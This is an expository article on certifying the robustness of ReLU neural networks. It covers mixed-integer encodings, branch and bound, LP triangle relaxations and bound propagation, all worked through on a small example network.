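# Certifying neural network robustness by splitting the network and relaxing integer constraints

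## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output changes by at most a stated amount when its input changes by at most another stated amount. For example, the input might be a camera image with slight noise in every pixel, and the output an estimate of the distance to the car ahead. A certificate covers every perturbation in the permitted range, including any that testing missed, so engineers want them for networks in vehicles, aircraft and other safety-critical systems.

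For networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of artificial neuron, a solver can compute the tightest possible limit by mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) reduces that time by cutting the network into shorter pieces and replacing most of the whole-number constraints with linear ones. The resulting limit is valid but larger than necessary. Judging whether the time saved justifies the looser limit requires exact definitions of the network, the property and the bounds.

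### ReLU networks and their notation

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, with no loops back. Write x⁽⁰⁾ for the input, which is a list of numbers. Layer i takes the values x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ from the layer before it and computes, for each of its neurons, a weighted sum plus a constant:

y⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + c⁽ⁱ⁾

The matrix W⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the weights and the vector c⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the constants, or biases. The value y is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

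x⁽ⁱ⁾ = relu(y⁽ⁱ⁾) = max(0, y⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here y is a value before the ReLU, and x is the value after it. The last layer may omit the ReLU, in which case its x equals its y. F is the whole network as a function from input to output. Other papers use different notation. For example, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) swaps x and y.

A ReLU is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. Once we know which neurons are active, every remaining step is linear, so the whole network is linear. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that a ReLU network is therefore a piecewise linear function, which divides the input space into flat-sided regions and applies one linear formula in each. Certification is difficult because there are so many of these regions.

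Wang and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs a and b, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, one output neuron and no biases:

y1 = a + 0.5b, x1 = relu(y1)

y2 = −0.5a + b, x2 = relu(y2)

output = relu(x1 − x2) = relu(relu(y1) − relu(y2))

At the input a = 0.5, b = 0.5, the pre-activations are y1 = 0.75 and y2 = 0.25. Both are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them, and the output is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If a rises by 0.1 to 0.6 and b falls by 0.1 to 0.4, the pre-activations become y1 = 0.8 and y2 = 0.1, and the output rises by 0.2 to 0.7.

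### Local and global robustness

Two numbers describe a robustness property. The perturbation bound δ limits how much each input coordinate may change (‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, where x is the original input and x̂ is the perturbed one). The output bound ε limits how much the output may change in response.

Local robustness concerns one given input x₀. A network is locally robust there if, for every permitted input x̂ within δ of x₀,

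|F(x̂) − F(x₀)| ≤ ε.

Global robustness concerns a whole input region X. A network is (δ, ε)-globally robust on X if, for every pair of inputs x and x̂ in X that lie within δ of each other,

|F(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ ε.

If the network has several outputs, the definition applies to each separately. The global property appeared in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an exact solver for ReLU networks. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) set out both definitions in nearly this form and explained why the global property is much harder to prove. Neither input is fixed, so the solver has to handle two copies of the network at once, and fewer neurons stay active or inactive throughout a large region.

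Much of the literature on classifiers instead defines local robustness as the predicted label staying the same. This definition is hard to extend to a whole region. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) points out that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes. Two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary have different labels however small δ is. A limit on output change avoids this problem because the scores on the two sides can be almost equal. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) keeps the label-based definition but requires two nearby inputs to share a label only when the network is highly confident about both.

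When robustness is defined by a limit on output change, the smallest valid global ε equals the largest of the smallest valid local ε values over all inputs in X. A global certificate therefore provides a local one at every input in X, including those the system has not yet received. This matters for a controller that must be safe over the next few seconds, because nobody can certify its future camera images one by one in advance. Local certificates at a finite set of inputs do not give this assurance, as the small network shows. With δ = 0.1, the largest possible output changes around four inputs are as follows.

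| Input (a, b) | Output | Largest output change for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.125 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An engineer who sampled only the top three inputs could prove local robustness with ε = 0.15 at each of them. But the network is not globally robust for the same ε, because moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) changes the output by 0.2.

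These figures follow from the slopes of the linear pieces. Where both hidden neurons are active and x1 exceeds x2, the output is y1 − y2 = 1.5a − 0.5b, and moving each input by 0.1 can change it by up to 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.2. Where only the first hidden neuron is active, the output is a + 0.5b and can change by at most 0.15. Everywhere else the output is zero. No piece is steeper than 1.5a − 0.5b, so 0.2 is the exact global bound, which Wang and colleagues also obtained with a solver. The steepest piece is a wedge between the lines b = 0.5a and b = 3a that covers about 15% of the input square. Three inputs drawn uniformly at random all miss it about 62% of the time. In two dimensions a fine grid would include points in the wedge, but an image has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and no dataset comes close to covering their combinations.

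Local bounds also vary between inputs in networks designed for real use. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs of a network from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, with δ = 0.018. Three inputs passed with ε = 0.01. Another failed at 0.01 but passed at 0.02, and the last failed at 0.02 but passed at 0.03. If they had tested only the first three, the results would have suggested an output limit less than half of what the last input required.

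### Exact, certified and attack bounds

For a given δ, the exact bound is the smallest ε for which the property holds, or equivalently the largest output change that any permitted pair of inputs produces. On large networks it is usually out of reach, and one works with two substitutes. A certified bound is a number that some proof shows to be at least as large as the exact bound. An attack bound is the output change at an actual pair of inputs found by search. Since the pair exists, the exact bound cannot be smaller than the change it produces. Hence

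attack bound ≤ exact bound ≤ certified bound.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point in the permitted neighbourhood and computes the gradient, which measures how the quantity under attack responds to small changes in each coordinate. It then takes a short step in the direction that makes the change in that quantity larger. If the step leaves the neighbourhood, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted point, and then it repeats the process. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes PGD as an iterated version of an older attack that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient.

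Suppose an attack on the small network around the input (0, 0), where the output is 0, uses δ = 0.1 and steps of 0.05 in each coordinate. It starts at (0.02, 0), where both slopes are positive, so it moves to (0.07, 0.05), where the output is 0.08. The second hidden neuron has now become active, and the slope in b is negative. The next step leads to (0.12, 0), which is projected back to (0.1, 0), where the output is 0.1. Another step and projection lead to (0.1, 0.05), where the output is 0.125, the exact local bound.

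When the same attack starts from (−0.05, 0), it never moves, because the output is zero at and around that point and so the gradient is zero. It returns an attack bound of 0, while the true value is 0.125. Practitioners therefore run PGD from several random starting points, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that one failed attack is no evidence of robustness, since the attack may have been too weak. More starts raise the chance of a good lower bound but cannot provide an upper bound.

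A certified bound comes from reasoning about all inputs together. If a and b each move by at most 0.1, then y1 = a + 0.5b moves by at most 0.15, and so does y2 = −0.5a + b. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so x1 and x2 also each move by at most 0.15. Their difference, and therefore the output, moves by at most 0.3. This bound is a global certificate because it holds over the entire input square.

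If the attack had been run only around the three inputs that missed the steep wedge, the best attack bound would be 0.15, and the exact value of 0.2 would lie between that and the certified bound of 0.3. The looseness ratio is the certified bound divided by the exact value, or 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. For networks too large to solve exactly, Wang and colleagues run PGD from each sample in a dataset and compare their certified bound with the largest change found. Here, that ratio would be 0.3 / 0.15 = 2. Using an attack bound can only overstate the certificate's looseness, because some of the gap may be due to the attack.

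### Soundness, completeness and failed certificates

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a bound that some permitted input violates. It is complete if, given enough time, it can certify every property that holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these definitions and notes that the terminology has varied. The two qualities are independent. For example, a program that runs an attack and declares the network robust whenever the attack fails is complete, because the attack always fails when no violation exists. But it is unsound, because the attack can also miss violations that do exist, so its declarations can't serve as certificates.

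Over-approximation, by contrast, is sound but cannot certify every true property. Suppose a design allows a change of at most ε = 0.25. The interval argument gives a bound of 0.3, which is too large to certify the network, and the best attack found a change of only 0.15, which does not violate the requirement. The network does meet the requirement, since its exact bound is 0.2.

The interval argument raised a false alarm because it did not account for both neurons sharing input b. An output change of 0.3 would need x1 to rise by 0.15 while x2 falls by 0.15. The first requires both inputs to rise by 0.1, but the second requires a to rise by 0.1 and b to fall by 0.1, and b cannot do both. Certification tools often return a suspected counterexample of this sort, and Fukuda and colleagues recommend running the network on it to see whether the violation is real. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the two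 candidate steps change the output by 0.1 and 0.2, both within the requirement, although these two runs alone would not prove that the network meets it.

A failed certificate should count as "unknown", not "unsafe". However, Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) observe in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a solver working with an over-approximated output range may report a violation when the property holds. They call a method complete only if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real.

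Software bugs can also make a theoretically sound verifier unsound in practice. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) exposed bugs in several established verifiers by planting violations in networks and training the networks so that attacks would miss them. Even a proof from a bug-free verifier normally applies to the network in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that it may not hold for the deployed network, because computers round numbers.

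A complete method can still run out of time before it settles a question. *FAME* (2026) classes exact mixed-integer solvers as complete, and other complete methods reach the same guarantee by splitting the problem into cases until each is settled. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, uses case splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on 60,000 local-robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and on the hardest of the six networks it left one question in seven unanswered. Each question concerned the neighbourhood of a single image and involved only one copy of the network.

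## Exact certification as a mixed-integer program

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and solvers can handle very large ones. A ReLU network is linear except for its ReLUs. Adding a 0/1 variable for each ReLU that could be either active or inactive gives a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that describes the network exactly, and its optimum is the exact bound.

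### Encoding one ReLU

Take a neuron with pre-activation y and output x = max(0, y), and suppose we know that y always lies between l and u. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that the range alone doesn't settle whether it is active. The encoding adds a variable z, which is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, and requires:

- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ y
- x ≤ u·z
- x ≤ y − l(1 − z)
- z ∈ {0, 1}

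If z = 0, then x ≤ u·z becomes x ≤ 0. Together with x ≥ 0, this forces x = 0, and x ≥ y then requires y ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The remaining constraint becomes 0 ≤ y − l, which always holds.

If z = 1, then x ≤ y − l(1 − z) becomes x ≤ y. Together with x ≥ y, this implies x = y, and x ≥ 0 then requires y ≥ 0. The remaining constraint becomes x ≤ u, which always holds.

Every solution of the constraints therefore satisfies x = max(0, y). Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, also proves the converse, that for every y between l and u, some value of z satisfies the constraints with x = max(0, y). That value is unique unless y = 0, where z can be 0 or 1, as Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) note in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*. The output is zero either way, so the ambiguity is harmless.

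A stable neuron needs no integer variable. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and the equation x = y replaces all of its constraints. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive, and x = 0 replaces them.

The bounds l and u must be valid, but they need not be tight. Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute them. It sets each input to the end of its range that minimizes the weighted sum, then to the end that maximizes it. In the small network, if a and b lie between −0.1 and 0.1, then y1 = a + 0.5b lies between −0.15 and 0.15. Using u = 1 for this neuron would be valid but looser than necessary. With u = 0.1, the constraints would wrongly exclude inputs such as a = 0.1, b = 0.05, where y1 equals 0.125. The solver would then return a maximum output of 0.1, and the certificate would be unsound.

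This is called a big-M encoding, after the large constant M traditionally used to switch a constraint off. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) applied it to ReLUs with one constant per neuron, using −M and M in place of l and u. Soon afterwards, *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) used a single "sufficiently large" M. The version above, with separate l and u, appears in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), and later work mostly builds on it.

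### Assembling the whole network

For local robustness around an input x₀, let x⁽⁰⁾ now stand for the perturbed input and let n be the number of layers. The program is:

maximize x⁽ⁿ⁾ − F(x₀), subject to

- x⁽⁰⁾ lies in X, and each of its coordinates is within δ of the same coordinate of x₀
- y⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + c⁽ⁱ⁾ for every layer i
- x = y for every neuron that is always active, and x = 0 for every neuron that is always inactive
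- the big-M constraints, with a separate z, for every unstable neuron

Running the network once on x₀ gives the constant F(x₀). The solution gives the largest possible rise in the output. Minimizing the same expression gives the largest fall, and the exact ε is the larger of the two changes. The region X must be definable by linear inequalities, as a box is.

For inputs within δ = 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5), interval arithmetic on the small network puts y1 between 0.6 and 0.9, y2 between 0.1 and 0.4, and the output neuron's pre-activation y3 = x1 − x2 between 0.2 and 0.8. All three neurons are therefore always active, so the program needs no integer variables. Solving the resulting linear program gives ε = 0.2, the same as the calculation from the slopes.

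Around (0, 0) all three neurons are unstable, since y1, y2 and y3 each have the interval range [−0.15, 0.15]. The possible states of the hidden neurons can still be checked by hand:

- With z1 = 0, x1 is zero. Then y3 = −x2 cannot be positive, and the output is 0.
- With z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, the output is at most a + 0.5b, subject to −0.5a + b ≤ 0. The maximum is 0.125, at a = 0.1, b = 0.05.
- With z1 = 1 and z2 = 1, the output is at most 1.5a − 0.5b, subject to −0.5a + b ≥ 0. The maximum is again 0.125 at the same point, where y2 = 0 and both values of z2 are allowed.

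The output at (0, 0) is 0 and can't decrease, so the exact local bound is 0.125. The gradient attack reached this value from its first starting point.

### Branch and bound

Checking every combination of 0s and 1s quickly becomes impractical, so MILP solvers use branch and bound, which tries to rule out many combinations at once. For a maximization, it works as follows.

1. Let every undecided z take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the problem into a linear program. All the original solutions are still permitted, so its optimum is at least as high as the true maximum.
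2. Run the network on the input from that solution. The result is an output that the network can really produce, so the true maximum is at least this high.
3. If the two numbers differ, choose an undecided z and create two subproblems, one with z = 0 and one with z = 1. Solve the linear program for each.
4. Discard any subproblem whose upper bound is no higher than the best real output found so far.
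5. Continue splitting the subproblems that remain until none has an upper bound above the best real output.

On the small network around (0, 0), the search can go like this:

| Values fixed | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14375 | Run the network at (0.1, 0.05), get 0.125, split on z1 |
| z1 = 0 | 0.075 | Discard |
| z1 = 1 | 0.1375 | Split on z3 |
| z1 = 1, z3 = 0 | 0 | Discard |
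| z1 = 1, z3 = 1 | 0.125 | Stop, since this equals the best real output |

The solver gets the answer from five linear programs without having to fix z2. The order of splitting and the information carried into each subproblem both matter. For example, y3 can't be positive once z1 = 0, so a solver that recomputed the ranges at that point would find the output neuron inactive and lower the bound from 0.075 to 0.

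Dedicated verifiers rely heavily on this recomputation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the common design, in which each subproblem fixes some ReLUs as active or inactive and the verifier then propagates new bounds through the network. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), all the top tools in recent verification competitions combine fast bound propagation with branch and bound, and no longer rely on a plain MILP alone. MILP solvers also use branch and bound, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) shows that several earlier verifiers are special cases of it.

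### Why the worst case is exponential

Each split replaces one subproblem with two. If the solver can discard nothing early, k unstable neurons lead to 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a billion for 30 neurons and about 10⁹⁰ for 300. More time helps little in such cases because, as Liao and colleagues point out, the number of branches a solver can process grows only linearly with time.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem entirely. The *Reluplex* paper argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which would mean that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in that proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They study whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given set, and a certificate has to show that none does.

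The hardness proof turns 3SAT into a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to logical variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or q or r". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. The expression 1 − relu(1 − p − q − r) equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. For a negated variable, 1 − p replaces p.

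But network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also exclude values such as 0.5. It does this with the expression relu(0.1 − p) + relu(p − 0.9), which, for p between 0 and 1, equals 0.1 only if p is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes every clause expression equal 1 and every one of these checks equal 0.1. A fast verifier for every ReLU network could therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

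Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. They also show that the difficulty lies in finding the correct state of every ReLU. Once those states are known, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The whole problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of ReLUs.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time certifier can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the exact one on every network. A fast certifier may still be tight on the networks people train, but this has to be measured.

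Trained networks are often much easier to certify than the worst case, because most of their neurons can be stable within a small neighbourhood. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives the cost as exponential in the number of unstable neurons, not in network size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The one with an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image took 3.5 seconds, and the one with 546 took 136 seconds. Some of the difference came from the number of alternative labels the solver had to consider.

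### Why tighter bounds help twice

Tighter bounds l and u can show that a neuron is stable, which removes its integer variable and can halve the number of combinations. They also help when the neuron remains unstable, because l and u appear as coefficients in the constraints. If z can take any value from 0 to 1, a neuron with y = 0 can have a relaxed output as high as −l·u/(u − l), although its true output is 0. This maximum is 0.075 when l = −0.15 and u = 0.15, and 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1.

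Looser bounds on the neurons affect the whole search. If all three neurons in the small network used −1 and 1 as bounds, the first linear program would give an upper bound of 0.78125 instead of 0.14375. The subproblem with z1 = 0 would have an upper bound of 0.5, so it could not be discarded, and splitting in the same order would take seven linear programs instead of five. The exact answer would still be 0.125.

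In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) measured both effects on 85 competition problems about digit classifiers. Interval arithmetic left an average of 634 neurons unstable. Computing each neuron's range by solving separate optimization problems, with the integer variables kept, left 102. Each competition problem is to prove that a certain safety margin never falls below zero, and the tighter bounds raised the first linear program's average lower bound on that margin from about −25,000 to −0.64. With a limit of 20 minutes per problem, the solver settled 37 with the interval bounds and 79 with the tighter ones, even though computing the tighter bounds took more than half of its average running time.

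Because tight bounds take a lot of computation, Tjeng and colleagues compute them progressively. Their verifier starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for neurons that still appear unstable. It stops tightening a neuron's bounds once the neuron's sign is settled, because tighter bounds would not change its encoding.

They also had the verifier compute l and u over all valid images instead of the neighbourhood of one image. The average number of subproblems rose from 1.9 to 650, although the verifier was still checking only one neighbourhood. This suggests that exact global certification would be difficult, because l and u would have to hold over the whole input region.

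### Stopping the solver early

A solver that runs out of time still has the best real output it has found and a proven bound. The proven bound is the larger of that output and the highest upper bound among the subproblems the solver has not yet ruled out. The best output found works like an attack bound, so only the proven bound can serve as a certificate.

Suppose the solver in the table stops after splitting on z1. Its proven bound is 0.1375, which is valid and only 1.1 times the exact bound. If the design allows a change of 0.14, the solver can stop there. But if the only input it had tried by then was (0.1, 0), where the output is 0.1, reporting 0.1 as the certificate would be wrong, because the output at (0.1, 0.05) is 0.125. In a minimization, the proven bound is lower than the best output found.

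Zhao and colleagues routinely use interrupted solves. They limit each problem about a neuron's range to 30 seconds and set the solver to focus on improving its bounds. They also stop as soon as the proven upper bound on a pre-activation falls to zero, because the neuron must then be inactive.

A solver stopped early may leave a yes-or-no question about one input unanswered, but the totals over many inputs still bound the failure rate. Tjeng and colleagues allowed 1,200 seconds per image. On the slower of their two digit classifiers, they found a misclassified input within the permitted perturbation for 4.21% of test images and certified all but 7.21%, so the true failure rate lies between those figures.

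Even a proven bound depends on the solver's arithmetic. Lomuscio and Maganti warned that rounding errors could make a solver report that an output is unreachable when the network can produce it. Gokavarapu proposes that the solver export a list of multipliers that justify the bound, which a separate program can check using exact fractions. In the last subproblem of the table, the output is a + 0.5b − x2, and the constraints include x2 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ −0.5a + b. Adding half of each gives x2 ≥ −0.25a + 0.5b, so the output is at most 1.25a. Since a ≤ 0.1, the output is at most 0.125. A full certificate needs one such calculation for each subproblem at which the search ended, including any still open if the solver stopped early.

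## Relaxing the integer variables to a linear program

A certifier can stop branch and bound after its first linear program (LP), in which every z can take any value from 0 to 1, and report the optimum as its bound. This avoids the exponential search, but the bound is usually larger than the exact one. The gap depends on what the constraints permit once z can be a fraction.

### From 0/1 constraints to a triangle

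For an unstable neuron, two of the constraints contain z: x ≤ u·z and x ≤ y − l(1 − z). Since l is negative and u is positive, we can multiply the first by −l and the second by u without reversing either inequality. Adding the results gives

(u − l)x ≤ −luz + uy − lu + luz = u(y − l).

The terms with z cancel, and dividing by u − l leaves

x ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

Every solution of the relaxed constraints therefore satisfies this inequality. Conversely, setting z = (y − l)/(u − l), which is always between 0 and 1, makes the right-hand sides of both original constraints equal to u(y − l)/(u − l). Any x up to that value is then allowed. So the relaxed neuron has exactly these constraints, and the LP doesn't need z at all:

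- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ y
- x ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

Liao and colleagues call this equivalence a folklore result and prove it by finding the z that permits the largest x.

In the x-y plane, the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its two lower sides are the ReLU, and its top side joins the ReLU's endpoints. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit this relaxation to Ehlers (2017) and note that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter. Any convex set that contains the ReLU's graph must also contain the line between its endpoints, and therefore the whole triangle.

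With l = −0.15 and u = 0.15, the top side is x ≤ 0.5y + 0.075. At y = 0.1 the true output is 0.1, but the relaxation allows any value from 0.1 to 0.125.

The formula applies only when l ≤ 0 ≤ u. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) points out that using it on a stable neuron would exclude real inputs. For example, y1 in the small network ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 around the input (0.5, 0.5). At y1 = 0.75, the top side would require x ≤ 0.45, but another constraint requires x ≥ 0.75. Only y1 = 0.9 would satisfy both, so the resulting bound could be unsound. Stable neurons must therefore keep their exact equations.

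### Why the relaxed bound is valid

When the network runs on any permitted input, every pre-activation y lies between its bounds l and u, and every ReLU output is x = max(0, y), so each pair (y, x) lies on one of the lower sides of its triangle. The equations for the weighted sums also hold, because the network computes those sums. The values from the run therefore satisfy every constraint of the LP, and the LP output at those values equals the network's output.

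This holds for every permitted input, so the LP maximizes over all real runs of the network and also over some combinations of values that no run produces. Including these extra combinations can't lower the maximum, so the LP's optimum is at least the true maximum. Likewise, minimizing the output gives a value no higher than the true minimum.

### How much error one neuron can add

The error at a neuron is the vertical distance between the ReLU and the top side of the triangle. This distance grows as y rises to 0, because the ReLU is flat there, then shrinks to zero at y = u, because the ReLU is steeper than the top side for positive y. The distance is therefore largest at y = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). The triangle has a base of length −l and a height of u, so its area is −lu/2.

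| l | u | Largest gap | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.01125 |
| −0.15 | 1.5 | 0.136 | 0.1125 |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

The first row is the range of y1 for inputs within 0.1 of (0, 0), and the last is its range over the whole input square. Making the range ten times wider makes the largest gap ten times larger and the area a hundred times larger. In the middle row, only u is larger than in the first row, and the largest gap less than doubles. The largest gap is always smaller than both −l and u, so a neuron causes a large error only if its pre-activation can be both far below and far above zero.

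Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. A relaxed output that is too high widens the range of every neuron it feeds, which enlarges those neurons' triangles. The problem is worst for a global certificate, because its ranges must hold over the whole input region. Relaxing the differences between two runs, instead of the runs themselves, reduces the problem because the differences stay small.

When the LP maximizes a weighted sum of neuron outputs, neurons with negative weights add no error, even if their triangles are large, because maximizing the sum pushes their outputs down to the triangle's lower sides, which match the ReLU exactly. Anderson and colleagues prove that for a network with one layer of ReLUs, the total error is at most the sum, over neurons with positive weights, of each neuron's weight times its largest gap. If every l and u shrinks by some factor, this bound shrinks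 by the same factor.

### Solving the small network's LP

For inputs within 0.1 of (0, 0), y1, y2 and y3 each have the interval range [−0.15, 0.15]. With x3 for the output, the LP is:

maximize x3, subject to

- −0.1 ≤ a ≤ 0.1 and −0.1 ≤ b ≤ 0.1
- y1 = a + 0.5b, y2 = −0.5a + b, y3 = x1 − x2
- x ≥ 0, x ≥ y and x ≤ 0.5y + 0.075 for each of the three neurons

It is small enough to solve by hand:

1. A larger y3 permits a larger x3, so x1 should be as large as possible and x2 as small as possible. This means x1 = 0.5a + 0.25b + 0.075 and x2 = max(0, −0.5a + b).
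2. Raising a increases x1 and never increases x2, so a = 0.1. Then x1 = 0.125 + 0.25b and x2 = max(0, b − 0.05). Raising b helps until b = 0.05, after which x2 rises faster than x1. The best choice is b = 0.05, which gives x1 = 0.1375, x2 = 0 and y3 = 0.1375.
3. The top side of the last triangle gives x3 = 0.5 × 0.1375 + 0.075 = 0.14375.

Wang and colleagues report this as 0.144, which is 1.15 times the exact bound of 0.125. Relaxing the first hidden neuron added 0.0125 to the exact bound, and relaxing the output neuron added another 0.00625.

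Tightening the range of y3 removes the second error. The interval range ignores the fact that x1 and x2 depend on the same inputs, whereas an LP for y3 takes this into account. Steps 1 and 2 have already found its maximum, 0.1375. Its minimum is −0.15, which the network really produces at a = −0.1, b = 0.1. With the range [−0.15, 0.1375], the last neuron's top side becomes

x3 ≤ 0.1375(y3 + 0.15)/0.2875.

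At y3 = 0.1375 this gives x3 = 0.1375, so the ratio falls to 1.10. The output neuron no longer adds error, because the top side of the triangle meets the ReLU at y = u, and u is now the maximum of y3 in the LP.

The remaining error comes from x1. The range of y1 can't be any tighter, since y1 reaches both −0.15 and 0.15. But splitting the input square along the line a + 0.5b = 0 makes this neuron stable on each side. On one side x1 = y1, and the LP for y3 has a maximum of 0.125. On the other side x1 = 0, so the output is 0. The exact bound is the larger of these, 0.125.

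Anderson and colleagues prove that the largest LP bound over all the parts of a split region is always valid and, for a single layer, never looser than the bound without splitting. To choose a split, they multiply each neuron's largest gap by its weight in the objective, pick the neuron with the largest product, and divide the region where that neuron's pre-activation is zero. They tested this on ten inputs to a flower classifier with four input features and three outputs. The LP certified none of the ten without splitting and all of them with one split chosen this way, while the average time rose from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds. Splitting along every neuron would make a one-layer LP exact, but the number of parts would double with each neuron.

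### Valid bounds without an LP solver

Tightening every range by LP takes two LPs per neuron, each containing all the layers before that neuron. Salman and colleagues did this for networks that classify small images, using a cluster of 1,000 machines. Their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. Most practical tools therefore avoid the LP solver and use weak duality, a property of linear programs.

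Write an LP as: maximize q·v subject to Gv ≤ h, where v lists all the variables. Give each constraint a multiplier of zero or more, and choose these multipliers w so that the weighted constraints add up to the objective, which means Gᵀw = q. Then every v that satisfies the constraints also satisfies

q·v = w·(Gv) ≤ w·h.

So w·h is an upper bound on the LP's optimum, and therefore on the network's output. Finding the multipliers w that minimize w·h is the dual problem, and any w that meets the two conditions is a feasible dual solution. The best w gives exactly the LP's optimum, but any feasible w gives a valid bound, so a certifier can choose the multipliers by a quick rule.

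In the small network, the top side of the first triangle gives x1 ≤ 0.5a + 0.25b + 0.075. An upper bound on y3 = x1 − x2 also needs a lower bound on x2. Multiplying x2 ≥ y2 by some α between 0 and 1, multiplying x2 ≥ 0 by 1 − α, and adding them gives x2 ≥ α(−0.5a + b). Therefore

y3 ≤ (0.5 + 0.5α)a + (0.25 − α)b + 0.075.

The right-hand side is largest when a = 0.1 and b is 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The bound is then

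0.1(0.5 + 0.5α) + 0.1|0.25 − α| + 0.075.

The final ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so this also bounds the output.

| α | Bound on the output | Ratio to the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.1375 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

Every row gives a valid bound. The best choice, α = 0.25, gives the same bound as the LP with the tightened range. The worst choice gives a looser bound than interval arithmetic, which gave 0.15, so it makes sense to compute both bounds and keep the smaller.

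Bound-propagation methods automate this calculation. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, works backward from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. For an upper bound, replace each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with a line above it, such as the top side of the triangle. Replace each one that has a negative coefficient with a line below it, such as x = αy.
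3. Substitute the weighted sums from the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

Drawing these lines requires l and u for every unstable neuron, so the certifier first applies the same procedure to each hidden layer in turn, treating that layer's pre-activations as outputs. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because they too can be bounded by two lines.

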